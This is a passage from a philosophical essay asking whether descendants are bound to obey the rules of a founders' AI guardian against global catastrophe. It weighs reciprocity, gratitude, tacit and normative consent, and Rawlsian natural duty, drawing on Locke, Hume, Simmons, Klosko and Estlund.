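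*Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (Heath, 2025) draws a related distinction by separating a standard pension arrangement into a retirement system, a pool for the risk of living a long time and a pool for investment risk. In Heath's view, only the retirement system is really cooperation between generations, because the two pools share risks among members of the same cohort. Similarly, a shared-restraint guardian might be centuries old, but most of the cooperation that keeps people safe on a given day would be among people alive that day.

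When generations overlap, even people who care only about themselves can have a reason to invest in their successors. Philosophers who model justice as a bargain have worried that each generation would invest nothing for its successors, since they can do nothing in return. In an earlier paper, Heath points out that this result appears only in models where generations do not overlap. People who expect to grow old under a shared-restraint guardian need the next generation to keep the rules too, so they have a selfish reason to maintain the scheme and to bring up children who think it worth keeping.

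None of this makes the founders' rules permanent, since the living can still release one another from them. Hume's argument from stability also allows for change. He accepted that every human institution needs some changes, and was glad when they favoured reason, liberty and justice. But he denied that any individual is entitled to make violent innovations, and thought them dangerous even for a legislature.

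### Passing the benefit on

A descendant who can't repay the founders might still have a duty to someone else to pass on what they gave her. Philosophers call this indirect reciprocity, and Brian Barry discussed it in 1989. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, a chapter on duties to people in the distant future, describes it as A giving to B, who then gives "back" to C.

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, analyses the form that runs from older generations to younger ones. On this view, each generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and it must pass on capital at least equivalent to what it inherited. Capital here includes technology and institutions as well as money and buildings, so the guardian would count.

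People usually don't owe anything for gifts, so we might ask why inheriting a benefit should create a debt. Gosseries replies that a generation that benefits from its predecessors' sacrifices and passes on nothing is like a free rider on an "intergenerational railway". This plausibly explains what would be wrong with dismantling a working guardian, selling the parts and leaving one's children to face a 20 in 100 risk.

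It is less helpful to someone who wants to preserve the founders' rules. Gosseries compares the intergenerational question to the notices in uninhabited mountain huts, some of which ask walkers to leave the place as clean as they found it. Suppose the builder of a hut also left an old stove and a list of rules about who may cook on it. The next party needs a warm hut, so a walker who installs a better stove and takes down the list has left the hut in at least as good a state for them.

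The descendants likewise inherited a risk of 1 in 100, and they could pass on good protection without keeping this guardian. The human inspectors imagined earlier would allow a risk of 2 in 100, but they would impose a lighter burden, leaving a typical successor better off overall. If we judge the inheritance by its overall value, the descendants would have passed on more than they received. If safety has to be equivalent on its own, the inspectors would not be good enough, and the descendants could give up the guardian only for something at least as safe. They would still be free to choose an equally safe arrangement with fewer rules.

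Under the shared-restraint guardian, protection reaches the next generation only if nearly everyone keeps the rules, at least until a replacement is ready. But Gosseries's formula specifies what a whole generation must pass on, and one person's breach doesn't noticeably reduce the protection her generation passes on. To explain why a particular descendant must do her part, we have to return to fairness among people alive at the same time. Under the self-sufficient guardian, a whole generation could ignore the rules and still pass on the same protection, provided nobody damaged the machine. Indirect reciprocity would then require only that descendants leave the guardian working for their children.

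The theory does not easily explain why the founders should have built the guardian, since they had not inherited one. Gosseries raises this as a general problem about the first generation, and notes that every generation could count as the first for the things it invents. Under the theory, people who inherit damaged things also owe too little. If neglect had let the risk rise to 10 in 100, the next generation would only have to pass on the same risk, even if it could easily repair the guardian.

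Another difficulty is that if a descendant must benefit her children because she is indebted to the founders, we have to explain how she can be indebted to people who no longer exist. Gosseries thinks this makes sense only if the dead exist in some morally relevant way, which many people deny. He therefore thinks that appealing to such a debt conflicts with the liberal idea that a state should stay neutral between such beliefs.

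Even without that problem, we might ask why the return should go to the young. In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, Gosseries (2009) puts this question to several versions of the idea, including one in which the return goes to older people, as in pay-as-you-go pensions, where workers support retirees. He also tests how well each version works when the population changes. Population growth is a serious issue for ordinary capital, because if twice as many people share the same inheritance, each gets half as much. But a guardian could probably protect sixteen billion people as well as it protects eight billion, unless it ran out of capacity for inspections.

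More fundamentally, Gosseries doubts that reciprocity explains justice at all. Most of us think that a society owes care to a person born with severe disabilities, and that how much it owes doesn't depend on what she has given or will give in return. Similarly, parents who had inherited no protection would still have a strong reason not to expose their children to a catastrophe. So having received protection may not be the main reason for passing it on.

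### Can gratitude require obedience?

An argument from gratitude avoids several of these problems, because people can be grateful to someone without cooperating with them, and can be grateful to the dead. In *Crito*, the Laws appeal to what Socrates has received from them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on political obligation found a hint of the gratitude argument in this appeal. The current version takes the same passage, together with the comparison between Athens and a father, as pointing towards a duty based on membership. On either reading, the Laws have to show that those benefits create a duty to obey them, which is the difficult step for an argument from gratitude.

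Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that people can owe gratitude to someone who only did his duty. He therefore rejects the objection that descendants owe the founders no gratitude because the founders had a duty to protect later generations. In his example, a medical student finds an accident victim who will die unless he reaches the nearest hospital, twenty miles away, within twenty minutes. The student drives him there over rough back roads and damages the suspension of his new Porsche. The student had a duty to do this, but Simmons thinks the victim still has an obligation to pay for the damage if he can, and that only gratitude explains this obligation.

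The repair bill is an unusually definite debt. Simmons says that a debt of gratitude does not normally require any particular action, except when a benefactor has suffered losses that we can compensate. This exception is close to Madison's rule that the living need return no more than the dead advanced. Obeying a rule doesn't compensate anyone for a loss, so a descendant would need another reason to think gratitude requires obedience in particular.

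The political theorist Nannerl Henry argued that obedience is the proper way to repay a government, because a government can't provide its services unless people obey it. Simmons answers that even if gratitude requires us to help with a benefactor's needs, it doesn't require us to do everything we can about them, and a citizen who obeys most of the time is already helping. He adds that our help doesn't have to take the form the benefactor most urgently needs. If Jones has to spend all day attached to a kidney machine to stay alive, for example, the people who owe him gratitude don't have to repay him by providing one.

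A. D. M. Walker tried to avoid this problem in 1988 by not treating obedience as a repayment. Klosko (1991), in *Four Arguments Against Political Obligations from Gratitude*, sets out Walker's argument before criticising it. Walker argues that a grateful person must show her gratitude, for instance by thanking her benefactor. She must also not act in ways incompatible with gratitude, such as harming him or acting against his interests. Walker thinks breaking the law harms the state, so gratitude forbids citizens to break the laws of a state that has benefited them.

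This is an improvement, because it is much easier to say what a person must not do to a benefactor than what she must do for him. But Klosko doubts that every breach of the law does harm. In a country with a trillion-dollar budget, nobody would notice the effect of one unpaid tax bill. Walker could say that a breach is against the state's interests even if it does no harm, but then gratitude would forbid far too much. Jokes about the Vice-President and criticism of the President's budget might also be against the state's interests, since they make it harder for officials to govern. If Walker instead forbids only substantial damage, he can no longer rule out the tax evasion.

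Walker also suggests that we judge each breach together with all similar breaches, drawing on work by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Klosko thinks Parfit's approach has serious problems. In any case, it would not count against the chemist, because even thousands of experiments as safe as hers would harm nobody unless they used up the guardian's capacity for inspections.

Another objection is that gratitude is too weak to support a duty to obey the law. Walker gives the example of a committee member whose benefactor would lose from a proposal. Gratitude gives the member a reason to vote against it, but Walker admits that his duty to the committee will almost always outweigh that reason. Aaron Ross Powell, discussing Walker's argument on a libertarian website, also writes that debts of gratitude "aren't trumps". Klosko thinks that an obligation that is nearly always outweighed could not require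 people to pay high taxes or serve in the army. Walker replies that duties to a committee are exceptional. Klosko answers that if the law forbade the member to do his committee duty, his duty to obey the law would surely outweigh it in almost all cases.

Klosko thinks gratitude can be strong. Its strength depends on both how much someone benefits and how much effort the benefactor made. A man who suffers bad burns saving a family from a burning house has a strong claim on them. Another man who calls the fire brigade may save just as many lives, but the family owes him little more than thanks. Great effort isn't enough by itself either. If someone ruins his clothes wading through a dangerous creek to rescue a page of your newspaper, he has been gallant, but you are not deeply in his debt.

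The founders might resemble either rescuer, depending on what they gave up to build the guardian. They might also have built it mainly to save themselves. Simmons adds that the members of a group very seldom share a single motive. Some founders probably opposed the guardian, while others supported it because they hoped to win the contract. A descendant could owe gratitude to an engineer who gave up twenty years of her life to make other people's grandchildren safe, but it doesn't follow that the descendant owes anything to the founding generation as a whole.

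Applied to this engineer, Walker's principle implies that descendants should not act against her interests, assuming that a dead person still has some. She presumably wanted people to live. Recklessly destroying the guardian would show contempt for that aim, but carefully replacing it with something better would not, even if it meant discarding every rule she had written.

### Gratitude to a machine

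The descendants might instead owe gratitude to the guardian, which does the daily work of protecting them. Simmons thinks that people owe gratitude only if their benefactor made some special effort or sacrifice. The benefactor must also have acted intentionally, voluntarily and without a disqualifying reason, such as a politician's wish for votes. In his view governments don't generally meet these conditions. Protecting one more citizen costs a government almost nothing, and the citizens' own taxes pay for it. He also suspects that it may not make sense to attribute motives to a government.

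The guardian in the test case also seems to make too little effort for descendants to owe it much. It can protect one more descendant with hardly any extra effort, and the descendants pay for its upkeep. Klosko discusses a strong swimmer, already in the water, who rescues a drowning man without any special exertion. Klosko thinks the man should thank the swimmer but owes him little more, even though the swimmer saved his life.

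Some of Simmons's other doubts apply less to a single AI than to a government, because the AI has no crowd of officials who each want something different and no private life apart from its job. Simmons allows that gratitude might support a political obligation to Rex, the absolute monarch in Hart's *The Concept of Law*, if Rex made significant sacrifices for his subjects for the right reasons. Rex both makes the sacrifices and gives the orders. If a guardian could fare well or badly, and gave up something that mattered to it because it cared about people, it would be a better candidate for gratitude than any modern state.

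People may owe a guardian gratitude even if the founders designed it to care, just as we thank kind people who didn't choose their upbringing. The case for gratitude would be weaker if the guardian protected people only because it was unable to do anything else, since Simmons excludes benefits that someone provides involuntarily.

Even gratitude of this sort would not amount to a duty to obey. If the guardian's strongest wish were for everyone to keep the founders' constitution, every breach would frustrate that wish, and Walker's principle might seem to require complete obedience. But if a man pulls a woman out of a river and then badly wants to choose her career, she doesn't have to let him. She can thank him and help him when he is in trouble, and still choose her own work. A grateful chemist could likewise take care not to damage or mistreat the guardian while she ran her harmless experiment.

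## Does living under the guardian count as consent?

Neither fairness nor gratitude clearly obliges the chemist to give up her harmless experiment, but a promise would. A tenant who has agreed to keep no pets can't keep a goldfish just because it bothers nobody. Likewise, if the chemist had freely agreed to keep all the guardian's rules, she couldn't justify breaking one by saying that her experiment was harmless. Consent is therefore the most direct basis for a duty to obey rules whatever they require. But hardly any descendants will have agreed to anything. Defenders of consent usually reply that people agree tacitly, by continuing to live under an order and enjoying what it provides.

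### Locke on land, lodgings and highways

The classic version of this reply is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to any earthly power. He says a man may owe a benefactor more gratitude than he can ever repay, but that this gives the benefactor no right to make laws for him.

Ancestors can't consent on their descendants' behalf either. A man must keep his own promises, but he can't bind his children by them, because a grown son is as free as his father was. Locke thought that governments accepted this in practice. If an English couple have a child in France, the child isn't a subject of the French king, since his father may take him away, or of the English king, since he needs permission to receive an English subject's privileges. Locke concluded that a child is born a subject of no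 government and may choose one when he comes of age. On this view, the founders' agreement to the guardian bound only the founders.

A father can, however, attach conditions to his land. When he joined the commonwealth, he put his estate under its laws, so a son who wants the estate must accept those laws. Locke calls this a voluntary submission, because the son could turn the estate down. He thinks people overlook this consent because they give it one at a time, as each comes of age, rather than all together.

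Locke then extends the argument to people who inherit nothing. He argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there for ever, takes a lodging for a week or travels on the highway. In effect, even "the very being of any one within the territories" counts as tacit consent. The duty to obey lasts only while the person enjoys the territory. A landowner who has given only tacit consent may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on land that nobody possesses.

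Locke thinks tacit consent obliges a person to obey a government but doesn't make him a member of the society it governs. A foreigner who spends his whole life under another government must obey it as fully as anyone else, but he is still not a member, just as a guest in another family's house follows its rules without joining the family. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and Locke thinks this membership is permanent unless the government is dissolved or releases him.

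### If there is nowhere else to go

A descendant benefits much more from the guardian than a traveller does from a road, but Locke's argument applies to her only if she can stop benefiting. Suppose that every landowner among the founders put his land under the guardian. Their heirs could turn down an estate, but they would have to live on somebody else's, under the same rules. Locke says that people in early times withdrew from the governments they were born under and set up new ones for as long as there was room. People would have nowhere to do that under a guardian that protects the whole planet.

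This also makes the duty last longer. Locke's traveller owes obedience only until he crosses the border, but a descendant would owe it from the day she came of age until she died. Locke thought only an express promise could bind someone permanently, and she would not have made one.

If the founders expressly agreed to the guardian and later generations only live under it, then only the founders are members in Locke's sense. Once they die, everyone on Earth is in the position of Locke's lifelong foreigner, owing obedience to an order that has no living members.

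Another passage in Locke fits the guardian better than the one about highways. He suggests that the first kingdoms may have grown out of families, because grown children kept obeying a father who had directed them since childhood and whose rule felt more like protection than restraint. He calls their consent tacit and "scarce avoidable". Descendants might well feel this way about a guardian that had protected them since birth. But Locke was describing places with so few people that a son who disliked his father's rule could easily move to empty land. If descendants have no way to leave, they can't avoid consenting, and there seems to be no reason to call it consent.

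### Hume's objections

David Hume's "Of the Original Contract" (1748) contains the most famous attack on this argument. Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that governments hardly ever had it, since nearly all of them began in conquest or usurpation. He says that even in the English Revolution of 1688, which defenders of the contract theory admired, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He also found it odd that every adult was supposed to have consented when almost nobody could remember doing so.

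Hume had several objections to the claim that people consent by staying where they are. One is that a person can consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. People born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to infer a choice that they would deny having made. This creates a problem for founders who want obedient descendants. The more successfully schools teach children that they were born owing obedience to the guardian, the less their staying under it can show that they agreed.

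Leaving may also be impossible in practice. Hume asks whether a poor peasant is free to leave his country if he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. Nobody would say that this man agrees to the captain's rule by staying on board.

The man should still do what the captain tells him, particularly in a storm, but so should a passenger who bought a ticket. If both have the same reason to obey in a storm, that reason can't come from the passenger's agreement.

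Hume next supposes that a prince forbids his subjects to leave. The ancient Muscovites banned travel on pain of death, and a ruler might sensibly stop mass emigration to avoid depopulating his country. Hume thinks such a law plainly takes away the subjects' freedom of choice, yet nobody would say it releases them from their allegiance. If so, their allegiance never depended on that freedom. A consent theorist could deny that they still owe allegiance, and many readers today would agree. But he would then have to say the same about people under a guardian, who are no freer to leave than the Muscovites were.

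Hume says the best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A settler from Mars who studied the guardian's rules before moving to Earth would be in this position. Yet Hume observes that people expect less allegiance from such an immigrant than from a native, although the immigrant's allegiance is more voluntary. This suggests that people don't treat consent as the source of allegiance. It is weaker evidence about whether they ought to, since the expectations Hume had in mind were largely those of princes who wanted to keep their subjects. Hume would not have accepted this distinction between what people think and what they ought to think, because he believed general opinion was the only standard for moral questions.

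His example of a usurper is harder to answer. A usurper drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years. The people hate him, but his troops are so well disciplined that nobody dares to complain. If living under a ruler counted as consent, they would have consented to him. Similarly, if criminals took control of the guardian and kept preventing catastrophes, the descendants would still live under its protection and use the roads. Since they would do this under either regime, their conduct can't show that they had agreed to the founders' rules in particular.

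### When silence means yes

Hume's objections don't show that tacit consent is impossible. In an ordinary example from Simmons, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks whether there are any objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members have agreed to the change and are now obliged to come on Tuesday. Their consent is tacit only in the sense that they expressed it by silence, and it is as deliberate and binding as a show of hands.

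Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only under certain conditions. The situation must clearly call for consent, and the person must know this. She must have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for her. If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, or if the company's tradition required them to turn a back handspring, the others' silence would not have counted as consent. Nervousness about annoying the chairman, or fear that he might not offer a lift to the station, would not be enough to invalidate consent.

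Merely living under the guardian doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody has asked the descendant whether she consents, so her silence isn't an answer, and she has no deadline for objecting. The founders could have provided a question and a deadline. Suppose every descendant gets a message on her twenty-first birthday that explains the rules and says she will be counted as agreeing to them unless she sends back an objection within 90 days. The question, the period and the means of objecting are now clear, and replying takes a minute. Whether her silence counts as consent then depends on what happens to people who object.

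If the guardian punishes objectors severely, silence shows only that people want to avoid the punishment. If it simply goes on protecting objectors, charging them 4 per cent and stopping their research, they face no penalty, but people have little reason to reply, and most ignore a message when replying would change nothing. An objector would at least have made clear that she had taken on no duty, but it would be rash to conclude that everyone who deleted the message had promised to obey.

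Locke's highways look very different from the board meeting, and Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply consent". A sign of consent is an act by which someone expresses an intention to consent. An act that implies consent may suggest that a person would have agreed if asked, make sense only if she is prepared to agree, or bind her as if she had agreed, although she has not. Simmons places using roads and enjoying protection in the last group, and he thinks any duty this creates comes from fairness or gratitude. A descendant who accepts the guardian's benefits may owe something for them, as Jones did for his water, but that duty would have the limits of fair play and would not amount to a promise to keep every rule.

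Treating residence as consent also has the awkward result that people who live under a tyranny have consented to it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that Locke must really have based the duty to obey on the quality of the government. Simmons disagrees, and compares consent to a promise. A promise to give a friend half of one's income is binding because the person made it, even though a promise to help commit a murder would not be. Similarly, Locke could hold that consent creates the duty to obey, but only when people give it to a decent government. If that reading is right, even an excellent guardian needs its subjects' consent.

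### Asking everyone

The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought a modern state could make residence a sign of consent if people understood what staying meant and had a genuine alternative. In *Crito*, the Laws of Athens claim to have done much the same. Tussman did not think staying was involuntary just because emigrating was unpleasant.

Simmons doubts that staying counts as consent, even if the state pays the fares of people too poor to leave. People generally value their home, family and friends above all else, and they can't take these with them. For many, emigration would be at least a small disaster, and he thinks this may be enough to prevent silence from counting as consent. He asks whether a prisoner freely chooses to stay in prison just because he could get out by wounding himself with a knife badly enough to be taken to hospital.

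According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harry Beran (1987) accepts that only express consent creates political obligation, and proposes that states formally ask their members to take on that obligation or refuse it. Those who refuse could emigrate, secede with like-minded people to form a new state, or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. Klosko and Horton doubt that these options would make the consent of those who stayed truly voluntary.

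People cannot emigrate to escape a planet-wide guardian. A seceding state would be either under the guardian's protection or outside it, so it would raise the same questions as a dissenters' territory. Suppose the guardian sets aside a large island where it neither protects nor restricts people, and where the risk of dying in a catastrophe is again 20 in 100. A baker who moved there would be 15 per cent worse off, not counting the loss of her friends. The biologist, whose losses under the guardian outweigh the gains, would be 10 per cent better off.

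So the island would mainly attract people who wanted to do the forbidden research. But an engineered disease would not stay there. To protect everyone else, the guardian would have to enforce its ban on the island too, and the biologist would then have no reason to go. Beran's proposal works for orders whose rules mainly affect the people living under them, but not for a guardian, which can't exempt anyone from the rules it most needs to enforce.

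The baker's case is less clear. Her alternative to signing is a much higher risk of death, which casts doubt on her consent, but a terrible alternative doesn't always invalidate an express agreement, especially when the person offering it did not create the danger. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still consented to it. The guardian did not create the risk of catastrophe, so its offer of protection resembles the surgeon's more than a robber's threat.

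But if the guardian also stops the islanders from building their own protective system, it is more like a surgeon who has closed every other hospital in the region. It would also ask for much more than a surgeon does. A patient agrees to one operation, and if the surgeon had demanded lifelong obedience in return, we would hardly hold the patient to the bargain.

Some smaller agreements would avoid these problems. A descendant who applies to be a safety inspector, or for a licence to run a high-security laboratory on published terms, has the acceptable alternative of doing another job. If she signs, she is bound by the terms even where they seem pointless. A chemist could then owe it to someone to give up a harmless experiment, but only because she had chosen a post with that condition.

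### Voting, libraries and the fire brigade

Things people already do may also count as consent. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. He thought it would be odd to say that someone who voted for Smith did not consent to Smith's holding office. Peter Steinberger (2004) adds many everyday activities, including calling the police or the fire brigade, sending children to a public school and using a public library. He regards these as active participation in the institutions of the state.

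Simmons answers that Plamenatz confuses two meanings of "consent". Consent can mean approval, and people who vote for Smith presumably approve of his holding office. It can also mean an act that gives someone a right he didn't have before, and only this kind of consent creates obligations. Many people vote with little thought and without intending to agree to anything.

The same distinction also defeats a popular argument that residence can't be consent. Since Hume, people have often argued that spies, gangsters and revolutionaries live in a country too, and that it would be ludicrous to say they consent to its government. Simmons replies that this shows only that they disapprove of it. A revolutionary who had sworn allegiance last year would have consented, even if he hated the government and was lying when he swore. Similarly, whether a descendant supports or hates the guardian doesn't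 settle whether he is bound by a promise to it.

Voting could be a sign of consent if a convention made it one. For example, the founders might print on the ballot that anyone who marks it agrees to keep the guardian's rules until the next election. Descendants who read this and voted would have agreed to something. But those who didn't want a duty to obey would have to give up their only influence over the rules, and a guardian whose rules are fixed would hold no elections.

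Steinberger's examples are less promising. A woman whose house is on fire rings the fire brigade because she wants the fire out, and she would be astonished to be told that by ringing she had agreed to obey every law in the country. She may owe the providers of the service she asked for something, such as a truthful account of where the fire is, but she has said nothing about unrelated rules. The same is true of a laboratory owner who asks the guardian for an inspection.

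Mark Murphy's proposal is more plausible for a guardian. He thinks a person consents to another's authority in some area when she lets the other's judgement replace her own there. Many descendants would probably do this about danger. A chemist who routinely asks the guardian whether a reaction is safe, and always acts on the answer, relies on its judgement. But people rely on weather forecasts in the same way without giving the forecaster a right to be obeyed. On Murphy's account, the chemist consents only if she accepts the guardian's judgement as settling what she must do. A chemist who plans a forbidden experiment because she believes it is safe has not accepted this, at least on that question.

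### Refusals that do not count

Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, calls the underlying difficulty "the problem of massive nonconsent". To solve it, David Estlund argues that some people are under authority without having consented, because refusing would have been wrong. He calls this "normative consent".

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund starts from the fact that we have many duties we never agreed to, such as the duty to help someone in need. Yet many people think we can have a duty to do as someone tells us only if we consent. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund points out that this view treats agreement and refusal differently. On this view, agreement creates authority only if it meets certain standards, so agreement given under duress is void, but refusal always blocks authority. Estlund asks why refusals shouldn't have to meet standards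 too. He proposes that if it is wrong to refuse, the refusal is void, and the person is under authority just as if she had agreed.

Imagine that a train has crashed and a doctor among the passengers starts telling the uninjured what to carry and where to take it. One man says he never agreed to take orders from her. That is true, but he ought to have agreed, and it seems wrong that his failure to do so could free him from the duty to follow her instructions.

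Nobody asked the descendants to consent, so they have not refused, wrongly or otherwise. Estlund thinks this makes no difference. If their refusal would have been void, a chance to refuse would not have freed them from the duty to obey, so they lost nothing by not being asked.

Gopal Sreenivasan objects that consent is redundant in this theory. He argues that whatever makes it wrong to refuse authority could establish the authority directly. The man on the train must follow the doctor's instructions because people will die if the helpers get in each other's way. It adds nothing to say that he ought to have agreed to follow them for this reason, and must therefore follow them.

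Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that Sreenivasan has only suggested that there might be a direct account of authority, without supplying one. Suppose someone may take your car only if you have made a contract with him. Saying that some other theory might allow him to take it, for the same reasons that led you to make the contract, would not refute this. Estlund adds that the obvious direct account, on which people must obey when it would be better if they did, can't be right as it stands, because someone may have authority even when other moral reasons outweigh the duty to obey.

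The comparison with the car isn't entirely fair, because signing the contract gave the man a right to the car that he didn't have before. The passenger on the train never agrees to anything, but Estlund's theory treats him as though he had. It is therefore more natural to suspect that the facts about the crash alone explain any duty he has to obey.

Estlund also replies to this suspicion that facts can guarantee something without explaining it. A gold medal in gymnastics guarantees that its winner is strong, but it doesn't explain her strength. So even if the facts that make refusal wrong always guarantee authority, they might do so only by way of the duty to consent. He also argues that his theory respects the will more than a direct account would, because a person is free of authority unless she has agreed to it or would have been wrong to refuse. He is more cautious about this last point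 in *Normative Consent and Authority*, where he allows that what someone would have chosen if she had done the right thing may reveal nothing about what she wants. Knowing that she would have eaten a sandwich if morality had required it, for example, would tell us little about her appetite. But he thinks the theory would keep its moral force even without any connection to the will.

This dispute matters less to the descendants than whether refusing would in fact be wrong. Under the self-sufficient guardian, it would not be, because a descendant who declined to promise obedience would make nobody less safe and would leave no useful work for others to do in her place. There would therefore be no wrongful refusal to set aside.

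Most people under the shared-restraint guardian might be wrong to refuse consent. One person's refusal makes no noticeable difference to anyone's safety, so it would be wrong mainly because it leaves the burden to others, which is the principle of fair play again. A biologist who honestly and reasonably rejects the whole arrangement could therefore refuse consent for the same reasons that exempt her from fair play, and her refusal would be valid. Nicolas Frank, another critic of Estlund's theory, warns that we gain nothing by combining the strengths of different moral bases if we also add up their weaknesses. Here the theory would have the same exceptions as fair play and would still lack the actual agreement that made consent attractive.

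Normative consent might nevertheless add something to the duty. In an emergency, the guardian may have to give orders that nobody could have written down in advance, and it may not have time to explain them. If descendants ought to agree to follow such orders, then on Estlund's view they have a duty to follow them even when an order is mistaken. A chemist told to leave her laboratory at once would have to go, even if she correctly believed there was no danger. This duty would be content-independent, but only where people would be wrong to refuse such an agreement. They could reasonably refuse to promise to obey a leftover ban on harmless chemistry, so Estlund's argument gives the chemist no duty to obey that ban. Estlund also intends normative consent to explain only the power to create duties, not to justify enforcing them.

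### Whether a promise would add anything

Sreenivasan's objection to Estlund resembles Hume's more general objection to consent theory. Hume divided moral duties into two kinds. People perform some, such as loving their children or pitying the unfortunate, from natural feeling. They perform others against their inclinations because they have learned that society could not survive without them. He put allegiance to government in the second group, along with respecting property and keeping promises.

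The consent theorist says we should obey the government because we have promised to. Hume then asks why we should keep our promises. He thinks the only good answer is that people could not trade or deal with one another safely if nobody kept them. But people also could not live together without laws and magistrates to protect the weak from the strong. The same social need supports both duties, so we gain nothing by deriving one from the other. Hume would rather say directly that we should obey "because society could not otherwise subsist".

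A defender of consent can reply that a promise settles which government a person must obey, while the general need for government leaves this open. Society needs people to paint houses, but only the painter who signed the contract has to paint yours. Hume admitted that the general obligation to obey is strong but that it is often doubtful which prince it is owed to, and he relied largely on long possession to decide such cases. This problem hardly arises under the guardian, because descendants live under only one protective order and can't join another. In this respect, Hume's account suits them better than it suited the subjects of rival kings.

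Hume's argument gives different results for the two versions of the guardian. Under shared restraint, the old danger returns if most people stop complying, so a descendant who asks why she should obey can be given almost exactly Hume's answer, that society could not survive otherwise. Under the self-sufficient guardian, society would survive without anyone's obedience, so Hume's direct reason fails. Here, a real promise to obey would add something after all. It would still bind her, because people need to be able to rely on promises even when a particular one turns out to be useless.

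Hume might argue that his reason for obedience covers even useless rules, because authority soon falls into contempt unless people obey it exactly. That is a serious worry for magistrates, who have few constables and depend heavily on respect. It could also matter under shared restraint, if other people heard about the chemist's experiment and began to break the rules without checking whether doing so was safe. But a guardian that can stop every dangerous project by itself doesn't need respect to keep people alive.

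## What reasons to comply remain if no debt exists?

Suppose every argument so far fails for some descendant. She never accepted her safety in Simmons's sense, she has honest and reasonable grounds for rejecting it on the guardian's terms, and she has promised nothing. She still has any duties that people have regardless of what they accept or promise. Rawls came to think that a duty of this kind, rather than fair play, explains why most people should obey the law.

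### A duty to support just institutions

By *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had given up the claim that citizens generally owe obedience as a matter of fair play. He used "obligation" for requirements that people take on voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought most citizens of a reasonably just society have no general obligation to obey its laws. But he thought they have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them, and that this duty generally requires them to obey.

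This appeals to defenders of the guardian because the duty doesn't depend on what a person receives. The hill farmer who pays 4 for protection worth 3 could not escape the duty by showing that she loses overall, and neither could the biologist, whom the guardian leaves 10 per cent worse off.

The drawback is that the duty to comply now depends entirely on whether the guardian is just. A minority that it protected but barred from public office could reasonably deny that they had to support it. People could also disagree about whether an institution that nobody alive can change is just, however good its rules were when the founders wrote them.

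What support involves also depends on the kind of guardian. Under the shared-restraint guardian, it mostly means keeping the rules, although Klosko pointed out in his dispute with Simmons that the natural duty does not easily explain why a single breach that makes no difference is wrong. Under the self-sufficient guardian, a descendant who ignores the rules takes away nothing the guardian needs. Rawls's duty requires people to comply with just institutions as well as support them, but it is hard to see how compliance serves justice when it does nothing for anyone.

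Rawls also thought people should help create just arrangements that do not exist yet, if the burden on them is not too great. So a descendant who believes a treaty between governments would be fairer than the guardian has a reason to work for one.

### Why this institution?

The standard objection is that a duty to support just institutions doesn't tie anyone to a particular state. If Norway and Denmark are equally just, a Norwegian seems to have as much reason to support Denmark's institutions as Norway's. But a political obligation is supposed to bind a person to one political community, normally her own, which Simmons calls the particularity requirement.

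Rawls's phrase "apply to them" needs explaining before it can serve as an answer. Suppose an excellent Danish charity started inspecting Norwegian laboratories, did the work fairly, and sent the owners a bill. Its inspections would apply to the owners in the sense that the charity had come and inspected their laboratories, but few people would say that the owners now had a duty to pay.

Most of the objection disappears if there is a single worldwide guardian, because descendants have no other guardian to support instead. Kant's version of the natural duty fits this case especially well. He held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and enter a condition of public justice together. For most of history, this meant people who lived fairly near one another. But if a disease made in one laboratory can reach everyone on Earth, no one can avoid living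 alongside everyone else, and a Kantian has a better argument for one order that protects against catastrophe than for the borders of any existing state.

But the chemist's natural duty doesn't settle which institution to follow if two just ones apply to her. Descendants would presumably still have national governments, and a parliament might license an experiment that the guardian forbids. The founders could have prevented this conflict by giving the guardian final authority over catastrophic risks and nothing else, although people would then argue about which risks were catastrophic.

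The guardian may also be unique only because it stops anyone from building an alternative. Its uniqueness would then be a poor reason for a descendant to have to support it, particularly if other institutions would have been as just. Criminals who seized the guardian would also rule as much territory as the founders' system did. Hobbes might have accepted that people would have to obey them. He claimed that people who submit to a conqueror have consented to obey him, but the encyclopedia suggests that, in his theory, people really have to obey anyone who can maintain order. Most philosophers since have required more of a ruler than the ability to maintain order.

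### Born into membership

Another group of theories avoids the problem of particularity by basing duties on membership. John Horton compares a political community to a family, since most people are born into both and both help form their sense of who they are. Horton thinks the duties that come with either need no further justification. Samuel Scheffler says that membership gives people reasons to do their share, as the group's own norms and ideals define it. These theories would fit descendants fairly well, because they don't require descendants to have chosen the guardian or benefited from it.

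Diane Jeske objects that relationships between citizens lack what matters morally in close relationships, such as affection and knowledge of each other's character. Defenders reply that a relationship can be valuable without being intimate. Even so, it is unclear what group the descendants belong to. They might well come to think of themselves as a community if they had kept one another alive for generations by restraining themselves, but if a self-sufficient machine protects them, they have little more in common than customers of the same water company. Scheffler's formula also refers to the group's own norms, and rules that the founders fixed permanently may no longer be the descendants' own.

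### The anarchist who keeps most of the rules

Someone who finds none of these theories convincing may become a philosophical anarchist. Philosophical anarchists deny that people have a general duty to obey the state, but unlike ordinary anarchists, they don't seek to abolish it. They reach their denial of this duty in two ways.

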